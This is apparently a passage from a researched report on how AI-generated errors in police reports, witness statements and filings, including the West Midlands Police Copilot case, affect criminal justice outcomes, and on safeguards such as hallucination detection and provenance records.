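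Guildford had also told inspectors that the force did not use AI to prepare the report. Another member of the force told them that the match came from Copilot. Guildford learned of this on Friday 9 January and wrote to the committee on 12 January to correct his evidence. He offered a "profound apology" and said he had honestly believed the Google explanation, according to Radio Royal.

The Google explanation had some basis, because the force's football officer had run a Google search. The intelligence manager had used Copilot as well. The finished report evidently did not make clear which search had produced the claim about the match, so four months later the chief constable was relying on what colleagues told him about its source.

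The committee accepted that Guildford had not intended to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But people within the force had disclosed the use of AI by 6 January, and MPs had asked him about it directly five weeks earlier. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" and found that the force had not authorised the use of Copilot. The Jewish Chronicle reports that an ethics panel had questioned only weeks before whether the force should use AI at all.

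### Whether the fabrication caused the ban

Many accounts of the case blame Copilot for the ban. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that police used Copilot to draft a report, and that false information in the report led to the ban. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. Gizmodo also linked the faulty report to the ban.

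The dates rule this out for the West Ham match, at least for the advisory group, which made its decision on 16 October and received the written report mentioning the match a week later. The match also does not seem to have turned the police against away supporters. The gold meeting heard about it on 17 September, but the force changed its position only after the Dutch call on 1 October.

The written report probably had little effect on who attended. By 22 October Maccabi had said it would not accept tickets for its supporters even if Aston Villa offered them, according to Hobbs (2025) in *Viewpoint*.

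There is a better case that Copilot's claims about Amsterdam influenced the ban. The national football policing unit's review described the force's assessment of Amsterdam as the "tipping point" in its decision. Some of the AI-derived claims were in the letter the chair received six days before the group decided. The officers who briefed the group on 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors, but Cooke points out that the gold and silver commanders would have had those errors in mind when they decided what to recommend. So even if the briefing was accurate, the recommendation could have rested partly on false information.

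However, the ban was already the likely outcome on 8 October, two days before the letter. The force also had reasons for concern. There had been disorder in Amsterdam, and supporters of the Polish club Legia Warsaw had caused serious trouble in Birmingham in 2023. In early September the force received intelligence, in which it had high confidence, that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. This was a threat to Maccabi's supporters rather than from them, but it was still a reason to worry about their presence. The police played down this threat when they advised the group.

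It would help to know when someone in the force asked Copilot about Amsterdam. If they asked before 8 October, the answers could have helped persuade the commanders that a ban was necessary. If they asked after the chair requested a clearer rationale on 9 October, the police were probably looking for support for a recommendation they had already decided to make. The Jewish Chronicle favours the second explanation, interpreting the committee's report to mean that AI research supplied a rationale on request. The committee concluded that the police had selected evidence one-sidedly to justify the ban.

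On the published evidence, Copilot probably strengthened the case for a ban that the force would have recommended anyway. The confidential material could change this assessment.

### Investigations since January 2026

The match went ahead with more than 700 officers from 25 forces on duty, and police made 11 arrests, Sky Sports reported. The policing cost about £2 million, even without Maccabi's supporters.

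After Cooke's findings appeared, the MP Valerie Vaz asked who had signed off the force's decision. The Home Secretary replied that the chief constable had made the final decision on what to recommend, according to Vaz's *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*. Guildford retired with immediate effect on 16 January and blamed a "political and media frenzy", according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. Wood (2026) reports in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* that he left with almost £60,000.

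The police watchdog, the IOPC, opened an investigation on 19 January and had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence by August. On 26 August it announced that it was investigating the conduct of five people (IOPC, 2026) and wrote to the Home Affairs Committee, which published the letter on 1 September. The IOPC saw an indication that Guildford, another senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct, the most serious category. It is investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct.

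The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the written report. The senior officer faces allegations about the report's accuracy and balance. The IOPC stressed that its notices do not necessarily mean disciplinary proceedings will follow, and there seems to be no published outcome yet.

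In the same announcement, the IOPC said the written report of 24 October had "underpinned" the decision to ban supporters. That cannot be true of the original decision, which the group had made eight days earlier. The report could have supported keeping the ban when the group reconsidered it.

The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026 under Cooke's successor, Michelle Skeer. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report repeated the finding about Copilot and recommended that chief constables put robust quality checks around any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI. It also called for new guidance that members of safety advisory groups should declare their use of AI and always have a person verify its output. West Midlands Police has said it no longer allows AI in similar intelligence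 work.

Dorset Police now face a similar decision. Bournemouth are due to play the Israeli club Hapoel Beer-Sheva on 28 January 2027, and in late November the force was planning for away supporters to attend. Gardner reports in *Israeli fans set to attend Bournemouth clash after Maccabi Tel-Aviv supporter ban* that the force's gold commander promised officers would carefully verify all intelligence before using it in any decision.

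## What a false record does to warrants, charges, pleas, trials and sentences

The football match that Copilot invented for West Midlands Police appeared in advice about tickets. In a prosecution, a false statement can affect whether someone is charged, whether they plead guilty and how severe their sentence is.

An error in a record can help the prosecution or the defence. Calder and colleagues divide the criminal justice process in England and Wales into eight stages, from community policing to probation, and consider how a language model's error at one stage could distort a later one. They look for cases that wrongly go ahead or wrongly stop. An invented detail in a witness statement can cause either. It may persuade a prosecutor to charge when the other evidence is weak. If the other evidence is strong, the defence may expose the detail at trial and make a truthful witness look unreliable.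 A statement that leaves out a threat may also lead to a lesser charge or to none.

Calder and colleagues identify 17 risks and give 42 examples. Most of the examples are hypothetical, so the list shows where errors could do harm but not how often they have. In one of the few real examples, the British tool ADA invented a description of a woman.

### One invented sentence, from statement to sentencing

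The following case is hypothetical. Two men, Ryan and Mark, argue outside a pub, and Ryan punches Mark once, cutting his eyebrow. Ryan tells police that Mark pushed him first and that he punched him in self-defence. Mark remembers very little. A neighbour, Mrs Lewis, watched from across the road and describes the push and the punch to an officer over the telephone. The officer's drafting tool adds a sentence she never said: "He was holding a glass when he struck him." The officer reads the statement back quickly, and Mrs Lewis signs it.

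A prosecutor deciding whether to charge Ryan must first ask whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction, and then whether a prosecution is in the public interest. If the file describes one punch after a push, the prosecutor might well conclude that a court would accept self-defence. But if the file also puts a glass in Ryan's hand, the force looks excessive and the offence more serious, so the prosecutor charges him with assault occasioning actual bodily harm. In many cases no lawyer reads the file before the charge, because Crown prosecutors make the charging decision in only about 35% of prosecutions, according to the CPS's *Casework statistics*.

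Ryan's solicitor receives an outline of the case shortly before the first hearing. Ryan says he doesn't think he had a glass, but he had been drinking and can't be sure. A neighbour with no grudge against him apparently saw one. The solicitor advises him that self-defence will probably fail, and that pleading guilty now would normally reduce his sentence by a third. The advice is reasonable given the evidence in the outline, and Ryan pleads guilty.

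In the case summary, Ryan "struck the victim with a glass", and the prosecutor repeats this to the court. Under the sentencing guideline for this offence, using a weapon indicates greater culpability, which can move the starting point from a community order to prison. A probation officer working from the same summary may also rate Ryan as more dangerous than he is. Calder and colleagues point out that such assessments can later influence the type of prison an offender goes to and, for longer sentences, parole decisions.

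Ryan could have disputed the claim about the glass without withdrawing his plea. A defendant who admits an offence but disputes an important fact can plead guilty on a stated basis. If the prosecution rejects that basis, the judge can hear evidence on the point in a Newton hearing. Mrs Lewis would probably have said that she never mentioned a glass. But Ryan would have had to be confident enough to dispute her statement, and a defendant who loses a Newton hearing usually loses part of the sentence reduction for pleading guilty.

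In another version of the case, Mark never pushed Ryan, the punch was unprovoked, and Mrs Lewis is the main witness. Ryan pleads not guilty. In court she describes the punch accurately and doesn't mention a glass. The defence barrister reads out her signed statement, which does mention one, and asks whether she was wrong then or is wrong now. If the jury decides that it can't rely on her, the false detail that made the case look stronger on paper will have helped a guilty man go free.

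### How often a plea replaces a trial

A trial gives Mrs Lewis a chance to disown the glass, but most prosecutions end without one. The CPS figures for 2025–26 show how cases finished:

| Outcome | Magistrates' courts | Crown Court |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea | 77.8% | 70.3% |
| Conviction after trial | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| Acquittal or dismissal | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Prosecution dropped | 11.5% | 15.7% |
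| Other | 4.7% | 1.9% |

Among convictions alone, guilty pleas account for about 94% in the magistrates' courts and 91% in the Crown Court.

The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) gives a lower guilty plea rate for the Crown Court, 61% in the last three months of 2025, with another 20% of defendants going to a jury trial. The Ministry counts only defendants who pleaded guilty to every charge, as a share of those who entered a plea. The CPS also counts defendants who admitted some charges and went to trial on others, but they made up only about 3% of its Crown Court cases, so other differences in counting must explain the rest of the gap.

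Calder and colleagues quote a Ministry of Justice figure of 73% for the magistrates' courts. The Ministry has removed magistrates' plea data from its published data tool because of concerns about quality, so the CPS figure is the better guide, although the CPS does not class its figures as official statistics.

In US federal courts, 97.7% of the 66,662 cases in fiscal year 2025 ended in a guilty plea and 2.3% went to trial, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*. Guilty pleas made up 89.8% of assault cases and 74.8% of murder cases. The Commission collects data on people who have been sentenced, so its total is comparable with the English shares of convictions, not with the rates in the table. Local police reports mostly lead to cases in state courts, for which recent national figures are hard to find. In a Bureau of Justice Statistics survey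 of felony convictions in state courts in 2006, 94% came from guilty pleas.

Most defendants know whether they committed the offence and can say so if a report is wrong, so high plea rates do not mean that false records are sending large numbers of innocent people to prison. A false record is more dangerous when the defendant was drunk, asleep or somewhere else, or when the false detail concerns how serious the offence was. Somebody who did throw a punch may plead guilty without contesting every detail in the report. Defendants also weigh the risk of a much longer sentence after trial, and those in jail may plead guilty because it is the quickest way to get released.

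A defendant may also have to decide whether to plead guilty before seeing the material that would reveal the error. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose, before a plea agreement, material that undermines a witness's credibility. A saved AI draft that differs from the officer's final report could be such material. Some states' rules require more disclosure to the defence.

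### The Maricopa County rulings

Two decisions that became public in November 2026 show how a court may react when it knows that AI helped write a record but doesn't know how much. Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, made both while reviewing arrests for probable cause.

One concerned a driver whom a state trooper arrested on October 29. The trooper's narrative described a car travelling at over 100 mph in a 65 mph zone, a smell of alcohol, bloodshot eyes, open containers and all six signs of impairment in an eye-movement test. These allegations would normally be more than enough for probable cause. But according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, the narrative ended with a note that Truleo's software had helped with it, and without the officer's original account Fenzel could not tell who had written the allegations. He was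 "unable to determine probable cause at this time" and released the driver.

Pereira and Watts, in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, report that Fenzel said the case could still go forward after the driver's release, and the driver later faced charges. He then missed his arraignment, according to a local report cited in Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI*.

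The other decision followed an arrest in Gilbert on November 12. Police had gone to a home where a woman was allegedly armed with a knife and breaking things, and the officer used Draft One for the narrative. ABC15 reports that Fenzel found no probable cause for aggravated assault, a felony, because the narrative did not adequately show that the alleged victim had reason to fear imminent injury. He found probable cause for two misdemeanours, disorderly conduct and criminal damage, but added that "the weight of evidence is limited" because he knew so little about what the software had contributed.

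The felony allegation in Gilbert therefore failed on its facts, not because of AI. Gilbert police said afterwards that a victim had told officers the woman picked up a knife and held it in front of the victim's face. Nobody appears to have published the full narrative, so it is unclear whether it included this account. The commissioner may have read the account and found it insufficient, or the narrative may have left it out, in which case the omission may have lost the prosecution its most serious charge.

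Both rulings objected that the court could not judge where the allegations came from. Neither found that the software had invented anything. The commissioner's concern is reasonable, because a drafting tool can't explain what the officer said and what the tool added. A critic could reply that American courts accept second-hand information at this stage, and that a judge would not normally reject a sworn narrative because a colleague had typed it. A colleague, however, can give that explanation. Still, releasing a suspect is a drastic response when someone could have asked the trooper to swear to the main facts in person.

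The rulings also give officers a reason not to disclose that they used AI. If the trooper had left out the note about Truleo, the narrative would probably have been accepted. Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county attorney's office had sent police agencies draft wording for officers to declare that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" and provided all the facts themselves. An officer who used a chatbot to correct grammar could honestly sign that, but one who used Draft One could not, because the software takes facts from the recording and writes the first version.

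Other courts may not follow Fenzel. A commissioner's ruling does not bind other judges, and Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised these concerns.

### False statements in American search warrants

A detective who wants to search a home swears an affidavit, a written statement of the grounds for the search. If the detective copies a false sentence from an AI-drafted report into the affidavit, the defence can challenge the warrant under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The affidavit in *Franks* described conversations with two people from the suspect's workplace about the clothes he usually wore. The defence wanted to prove that the detectives who swore the affidavit had never spoken to those two people.

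The Court held that a defendant is entitled to a hearing only after identifying the false statement and offering evidence that the officer made it knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The judge then sets the statement aside, and if the rest of the affidavit would still justify the warrant, the challenge fails. Otherwise the court holds the hearing, and if the defendant proves the claim on the balance of probabilities, the court excludes the evidence from the search.

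Suppose an affidavit for the search of a garage relies on an anonymous tip and on a sentence from a police report in which the suspect says that he keeps guns there. The body-camera recording shows that he did not say this. The tip alone would not justify a search, so the false sentence is essential. Under *Franks*, the defendant still has to prove that the officer included it knowingly or recklessly; an honest mistake or negligence is not enough. An officer who read the draft carefully and missed the false sentence made an honest mistake, and one who read it hastily was perhaps negligent. An officer who doubted the sentence and swore to it anyway was probably reckless. A court could find an officer who signed without reading the draft either negligent or reckless.

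The proof is harder when a statement passes from one officer to another. The Court noted in *Franks* that police cannot protect one officer's deliberate lie by having an unsuspecting colleague swear to it. But when a model fabricates a sentence and everyone who passes it on believes it, perhaps no one has lied. The defendant also needs evidence before the hearing that the sentence is false, which is difficult to get without the recording.

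*Herring v. United States* (2009) deals with errors in police records more directly. In 2004 Bennie Dean Herring went to collect something from his impounded truck in Coffee County, Alabama. An investigator asked whether a neighbouring county had a warrant for him, and that county's computer record showed one. Officers arrested him and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within about 15 minutes, staff in the neighbouring county discovered that a court had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier and that nobody had updated the record.

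The Supreme Court voted five to four to allow the drugs and the gun as evidence. The majority reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that excluding it after an isolated, negligent record-keeping error would deter too little to justify letting a guilty person go free. Courts could still exclude evidence after deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct and, in some circumstances, after "recurring or systemic negligence". Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, argued that the risk of losing evidence gives police a reason to keep their databases accurate.

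### Whether known software faults are systemic negligence

The majority's exception gives defence lawyers an argument about AI. If a police department knows that its software sometimes invents details and keeps using it without measuring the errors or preserving the drafts, the mistakes are predictable results of its choice rather than isolated errors, much as they would be if it knew that its warrant database was full of withdrawn warrants. The argument would be strongest against a department that had specific notice. In Lafayette, Indiana, for example, officers testing Axon's Form One reported that it got names and number plates wrong. If the department had adopted it anyway and a wrong plate had led to an unlawful search, a court would have had written evidence of what the department knew.

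A prosecutor could answer that nobody has shown these tools to be worse than officers. In the Phoenix study, officers writing from memory made about nine errors per report, and courts don't treat reliance on memory as systemic negligence. This is a serious objection to a general attack on AI drafting, but it is weaker when the tool is known to make errors about the kind of fact that justified the search.

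Another reply is that departments require officers to review and sign each draft, which looks like a reasonable precaution. The defence would argue that research on automation bias gives departments good reason to expect officers to miss some plausible errors. The weight of that research would depend on whether the department had acted on it, for example by checking a sample of reports against recordings.

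A third reply is that excluding evidence would deter little, because the fault lies in a company's product and exclusion does not punish the company. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), the Supreme Court declined to exclude evidence after what it took to be a court clerk's error, partly because the threat of exclusion would do little to change clerks' behavior. But police departments choose their software, negotiate the contract and decide on the settings, so losing cases would give them a strong reason to choose differently.

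No court seems to have accepted the systemic negligence argument in a case about an AI-drafted report. A more basic limit is that the argument applies only to searches and arrests that relied on a false record, and most police reports describe an arrest that has already happened. The legality of a warrantless arrest depends on what the officer knew at the time, so a false report written later does not make the arrest unlawful.

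A false report can make the detention that follows unlawful. In *Manuel v. City of Joliet* (2017), police had found a bottle of pills on Elijah Manuel. A field test and a laboratory test were both negative, but a technician reported that one pill was positive for ecstasy. A judge relied on the resulting complaint, and Manuel spent 48 days in jail. The Supreme Court held that he could challenge that detention under the Fourth Amendment, even though a judge had approved it. His remedy was a claim for damages, which comes too late for someone who has already pleaded guilty to get out of jail. The case involved alleged deliberate falsehoods, so it doesn't settle what happens when police believe an error produced by software.

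### Unfair evidence and disclosed drafts in England and Wales

English judges have a broader power. Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets a court exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would have too adverse an effect on the fairness of the proceedings. The defendant does not have to prove that an officer lied or was reckless. A judge could exclude a machine translation if nobody could establish how accurate it was. Calder and colleagues suggest that evidence might also be vulnerable if an AI tool had exposed sensitive information about the case.

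The section 78 power is less useful against a single invented sentence in a statement. When a witness testifies in person, the court usually hears the witness rather than the statement, and the prosecution will not try to rely on a sentence the witness disowns. The power matters more when the lawyers have agreed to read a statement aloud. It has almost no role after a guilty plea, because the prosecution no longer has to prove the offence with evidence.

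Excluding evidence also works less well in the magistrates' courts, which deal with more than 90% of criminal cases. In the Crown Court, the judge can decide whether to admit disputed evidence while the jury is out of the room. Magistrates decide both whether evidence is admissible and whether the defendant is guilty. If they exclude an AI-drafted passage about a weapon, they must then disregard something they have already read, which may still influence them.

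In more extreme cases, a court can stop a prosecution as an abuse of its process. Calder and colleagues say this could happen if an officer breached the rules on police powers after relying on out-of-date guidance from an AI tool, though most breaches would not lead to it.

Disclosure can reveal what the software added, but it also creates more work and new grounds for argument. Hertfordshire Constabulary found that it needed to disclose every version of the transcript and statement officers produced with ADA. A court could infer from a long series of drafts that police had shaped the witness's account, even if the officer was only correcting the model's mistakes. If an officer typed the instructions, the court may also want to know whose version of events the statement gives. The allegations about Copilot in *R v Jerome Gibson*, where an officer asked for a "tear-jerking" statement, show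 why those instructions matter as much as the drafts.

Drafts are also least likely to help defendants who plead guilty early. In a magistrates' court, the main statutory duty to disclose unused material begins only after a not guilty plea. Prosecutors have a more limited duty before then, but it probably wouldn't lead them to disclose a draft that nobody had recognised as important. In the constructed case, comparing Mrs Lewis's interview with her statement would have revealed the invented glass, but Ryan would have pleaded guilty before anyone had to compare the two.

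### The computer presumption and the Post Office

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the 1984 Act used to require anyone relying on a computer record to show that the machine had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. That left the older common-law presumption, under which the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable only if the defendant first points to some evidence of a fault.

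The Post Office scandal showed how hard that can be. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible for the shortfalls, and courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. A sub-postmaster saw only the wrong balance on the screen, while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known errors.

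Many of the sub-postmasters pleaded guilty. Josephine Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, had taken nothing but admitted false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

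The presumption was only partly to blame. The Court of Appeal mainly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it knew. A stricter rule on computer evidence would have exposed the system's faults earlier only if the people certifying it had been honest about them. But the presumption made their silence more effective, because defendants needed evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that the system was working properly.

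The presumption fits language models badly for a different reason. Horizon's false shortfalls came from defects, but a language model can invent a sentence while working normally. Proof that the software was working normally is therefore very weak evidence that a particular sentence is true.

Often the presumption will not apply. A witness who signs an AI-drafted statement adopts it as her own, so the court treats it as a person's account. The presumption is more likely to matter when the prosecution relies on output that no human witness can vouch for, such as a machine transcript of a conversation between two people who refuse to testify. Calder and colleagues describe several obstacles for a defendant who wants to challenge such output. The same input may produce a different result on another day, so repeating the process is not a proper test. The police may not have recorded the tool's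 version and settings, or the supplier may have gone out of business. It is also unclear who would count as an expert on how such a tool works.

Reform was still at an early stage when the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the subject between January and April 2025. It was considering whether to treat records from complex software differently from everyday digital material such as text messages. An AI-drafted statement would be hard to place in either group, because it reads like a person's words but software may have chosen them. In 2026, Calder and colleagues were still citing the Ministry's call as a sign that the courts needed clearer guidance on AI.

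### Invented citations in prosecutors' filings

Fabrication can also enter a case through lawyers' arguments. In 2025 Jesse Wilson, the district attorney of Nevada County, California, acknowledged that a prosecutor in his office had used AI to prepare a filing that contained an inaccurate citation. He said the office withdrew the filing once it discovered the error. Defence lawyers told the California Supreme Court that they had found similar errors in other filings from the office, including in the case of a man who was in jail awaiting trial. The office acknowledged using AI in only one of the cases.

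A false citation can lead a judge to believe that the law allows a search or requires someone to stay in jail, though it can't invent evidence of what the defendant did. It is much easier to catch than a false fact because anyone with access to a legal database can look up the case, but this protects a defendant only if the opposing side checks. In a civil case in Mississippi, both legal teams filed AI-written briefs with fake citations, and the judge cancelled the trial and disqualified four lawyers, according to NDTV's *British Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Fabricate Evidence In Multiple Cases*. A defendant who has no lawyer, or whose lawyer has very little time for each case, is in a poor position to check what a prosecutor cites.

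### The Derbyshire investigations

The most serious allegation about AI and evidence in Britain concerns intent rather than hallucination. In June 2026 Derbyshire Police removed a detective from front-line duties and began a criminal investigation on suspicion of perverting the course of justice. Irish Legal News' *England* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the detective allegedly used a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. He allegedly told it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material likely to support a charge. One source said he had used "good-sounding words" to reach outcomes he believed were justified.

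The detective had worked on rape cases, and some convictions are under review. The CPS has said it is in contact with defence lawyers and courts, but has not said how many cases are involved. Thorne notes that nobody had been charged by August, and the allegations remain unproven.

If they are true, the model may have followed its instructions exactly. The case would then be weak evidence of how often models invent things unprompted, but strong evidence of how easily somebody could produce a persuasive false record. Detectives have always been able to exaggerate a summary, but a chatbot makes it quicker to do so across many files and in wording that does not sound like their own. Reviewers will have to establish whether each document contained false facts or only stronger language, because a summary that calls an attack "horrific" is much less likely to make a conviction unsafe than one that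 invents a threat.

In a separate misconduct investigation, the IOPC is examining allegations that another Derbyshire detective used Copilot to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations. HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία*, citing the Financial Times, says that the officer is a detective chief inspector and that the allegations concern decision logs, in which investigators record their reasons at each stage of a case. Defence lawyers can ask to see these logs. If a model supplied the reasons afterwards, a court would be reading a plausible explanation for a decision instead of the detective's actual reasons. This investigation, too, has no published outcome yet.

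### Whether a fabrication has caused a wrongful conviction

No court appears to have overturned a conviction because a language model fabricated something in the investigative record. The nearest decisions concern sentences. In *Gibson*, the sentencing judge had relied only on facts the victim had given in interview. An Arizona appeal court ordered a new sentencing hearing in September 2026 for a man convicted of manslaughter, because the judge had considered an AI-generated video of the dead victim addressing the court. Pereira and Watts quote the appeal court's finding that this made the sentencing "fundamentally unfair". The conviction stood. The victim's sister had presented the video openly, and nobody had mistaken it for a recording.

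The lack of a confirmed wrongful conviction traced to a model is only weak evidence that none has happened. Someone would have to notice the false statement, show that software wrote it and show that it affected the outcome. A guilty plea removes the most likely opportunity to notice the statement, and deleting the draft removes much of the proof. Minor cases, where Ferguson expects AI-assisted reports to matter most, also lead to the fewest appeals.

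Too little time may also have passed for such cases to come to light. Draft One has been on sale since April 2024. Courts were convicting sub-postmasters on Horizon's figures by about 2000 but did not quash any of those convictions until December 2020.

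## Safeguards and the step at which each one works

Several people could have kept the invented glass out of the case against Ryan. The developer could have made the model less likely to add it, and the drafting tool could have flagged a sentence with no basis in the telephone call. The police could have kept a recording of the call and the first draft, so the defence could compare them with the statement. The force could have barred such software from witness statements.

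### Abstaining, and asking the model again

Developers can train a model to abstain when it lacks information, and can penalise confident errors more than abstentions when they score its tests. In a police draft, abstaining means leaving a gap for the officer to fill, as Draft One does with its INSERT prompts. This works when information is missing, but not when the speech recogniser has turned "no threats" into "threats", because the transcript then looks complete.

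Another approach is to let the model answer and then test whether it was guessing. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) notes that this method measures uncertainty about meaning rather than wording and can be used without knowing the right answer.

*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, sets out the calculation. The software puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness. A second model compares the answers and groups two together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "He was born on 7 March" and "His birthday is March 7" would go in the same group. Each group c has a probability p_c, which is the combined weight of its answers, and the semantic entropy is:

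H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Suppose the software asks the model ten times for a man's date of birth, and every answer has equal weight. If the model gives ten different dates, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. If nine answers agree and one differs, it is about 0.33, and if all ten agree, it is 0. A developer can set the software to withhold the answer or warn the user when the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

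The entropy is also 0 if all ten answers give the same wrong date. The calculation uses only the model's own answers, so it can measure whether they agree but not whether they are true. If a model never learned the birthday, its guesses will vary, but a model that learned a misprinted date may repeat it every time. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) calls such errors "high-certainty hallucinations" and acknowledges that methods based on a model's output probabilities may miss them.

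*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that wrong answers a model repeats across many samples stayed as common or became more common as models grew. All four detection methods it tested had clear weaknesses on these errors. Adding a second model to the check improved detection, probably because two models do not always learn the same falsehoods. But if both models read a transcript with a misheard word, both may repeat it. *The Six Sigma Agent* says its design guarantees reliable output through redundancy, which could be true only if the errors were largely independent.

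A police report contains many claims, so a detector has to test them separately. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy for this purpose. The model writes 25 versions of a text, and another model judges whether each version supports a given claim, contradicts it or does neither. The score is the entropy across those three groups, which has a maximum of ln 3, about 1.1.

This score could miss some inventions in a police draft. Suppose a knife appears in the draft and in one of the 25 other versions, while the remaining 24 contain no weapon. The entropy is only about 0.17 because nearly all the versions fall into one group, so the knife would look safe even though the model almost never wrote about it. Counting how many versions support the claim would give a better warning.

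Another difficulty is that semantic entropy takes extra computation, because the model must always generate several answers (*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, 2026). According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have since built detectors that need less computation and look for signs of uncertainty in the model's internal activity, including some for long texts. A police force that buys a finished product usually has no access to that activity, so it would depend on the supplier to install such a detector.

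Detectors also raise false alarms. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* warns that its method, which needs only one answer, may flag a model's uncertainty about wording, especially near the start of the answer. An officer who sees several false warnings in every draft may stop reading them.

Police records could help developers build better hallucination detectors. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof by Karbasi and colleagues that automated detection is impossible if the detector learns only from correct examples, but possible if experts also supply labelled errors. A force that kept its first drafts and officers' corrections would have such errors, except the ones officers missed.

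### Checking the draft against its source

Some police believe that a tool limited to the recording cannot invent anything. In *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software*, Mahony quotes Captain Ryan Maynard of the Connecticut State Police as saying of Axon's software, "It is not going to fill in gaps."

In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University produced police reports with three kinds of generative AI and found that models do fill in gaps. In one assault case, the input stated that the victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the draft stated that the victim had refused to go. The Federation does not name the products, so this is not a direct test of Maynard's claim, but the false threat in the Australian test came from Draft One itself.

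Software can look for such errors by splitting the draft into separate claims and checking whether the source supports each one. If the source says only that the victim did not go to a medical facility, the claim "The victim refused to go" should fail, because someone might not go for many other reasons.

A checking model can share the drafting model's mistaken associations. *SB 524* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) describes testimony about an AI tool that listened to a patient with HIV mention pine needles in the yard and described the patient as an intravenous drug user. A checking model that also associates HIV and needles with drug use might approve that description.

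Comparing the draft with the transcript cannot reveal a misheard word, because the word is in both. It will also flag true statements about things the officer saw but nobody mentioned. To look for omissions, the software would have to check whether the draft includes each point in the transcript. Most of an hour's conversation does not belong in a report, so the software would also have to judge which omissions matter.

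A drafting tool could also link each sentence to the time in the recording that supports it, so the officer could click on a quotation and hear those few seconds. ADA's sentence about clear weather would have no matching time, so the officer would know to check it without replaying the whole interview.

The link could itself be wrong. In the tests by Magesh and colleagues, legal research tools sometimes linked to real documents that did not support their answers. A sentence such as "he became increasingly aggressive" may also be based on ten minutes of recording rather than one moment. There seems to be no published test of whether such links help officers catch more errors. They might even make officers less careful, if a linked sentence looks as if someone has already verified it.

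Human review remains necessary, but the Carnegie Mellon research is further reason to doubt that it is enough. The researchers asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of these errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. This was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI text. They had presumably not been at the incidents, so officers who review their own reports may do better.

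### The officer's own account first

Before reading any draft, an officer can record what he or she saw, heard and thought. This preserves the officer's memory as evidence separate from the draft, and adds facts that a microphone cannot capture. Patrick Griffin, Connecticut's chief state's attorney, told Mahony that a report can draw on what an officer sees, smells or fears. Without such an account, he said, officers would be "swearing under oath to what a computer believes it heard".

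The account also helps establish provenance. In the Arizona drink-driving case, attaching the trooper's original account would have addressed much of the court commissioner's objection.

If officers have to write a full report before they see the draft, the software can save them very little time. A department could instead ask them to dictate for two minutes about what the recording does not show, such as what they saw and why they used force. An officer's first account will still contain errors of memory, and the defence might use differences between the dictation and the final report to attack an honest officer.

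### What to keep with the report

Safeguards at a handover help a later reader find where an error came from, but they do not remove it. According to Police1, police lawyer Eric Atstupenas told chiefs to be ready to say who wrote a report, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether the agency can prove how it was created.

Suppose a report states that a man was holding a knife. The first draft shows whether the software wrote this or the officer added it later. If the officer added it, an edit history shows when. The recording may show whether anyone mentioned a knife, and the officer's instructions show whether he asked the software to include one.

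Recording the model version as well would help a force find every report affected by a faulty update. Forensic Focus' *Managing GenAI Risk In Police Investigations* recommends that forces retest the software after every model change. It also advises them to save instructions, drafts and outputs with the time, case number and user's identity. An officer who uses a chatbot without logging in may lose all of these records when the session ends.

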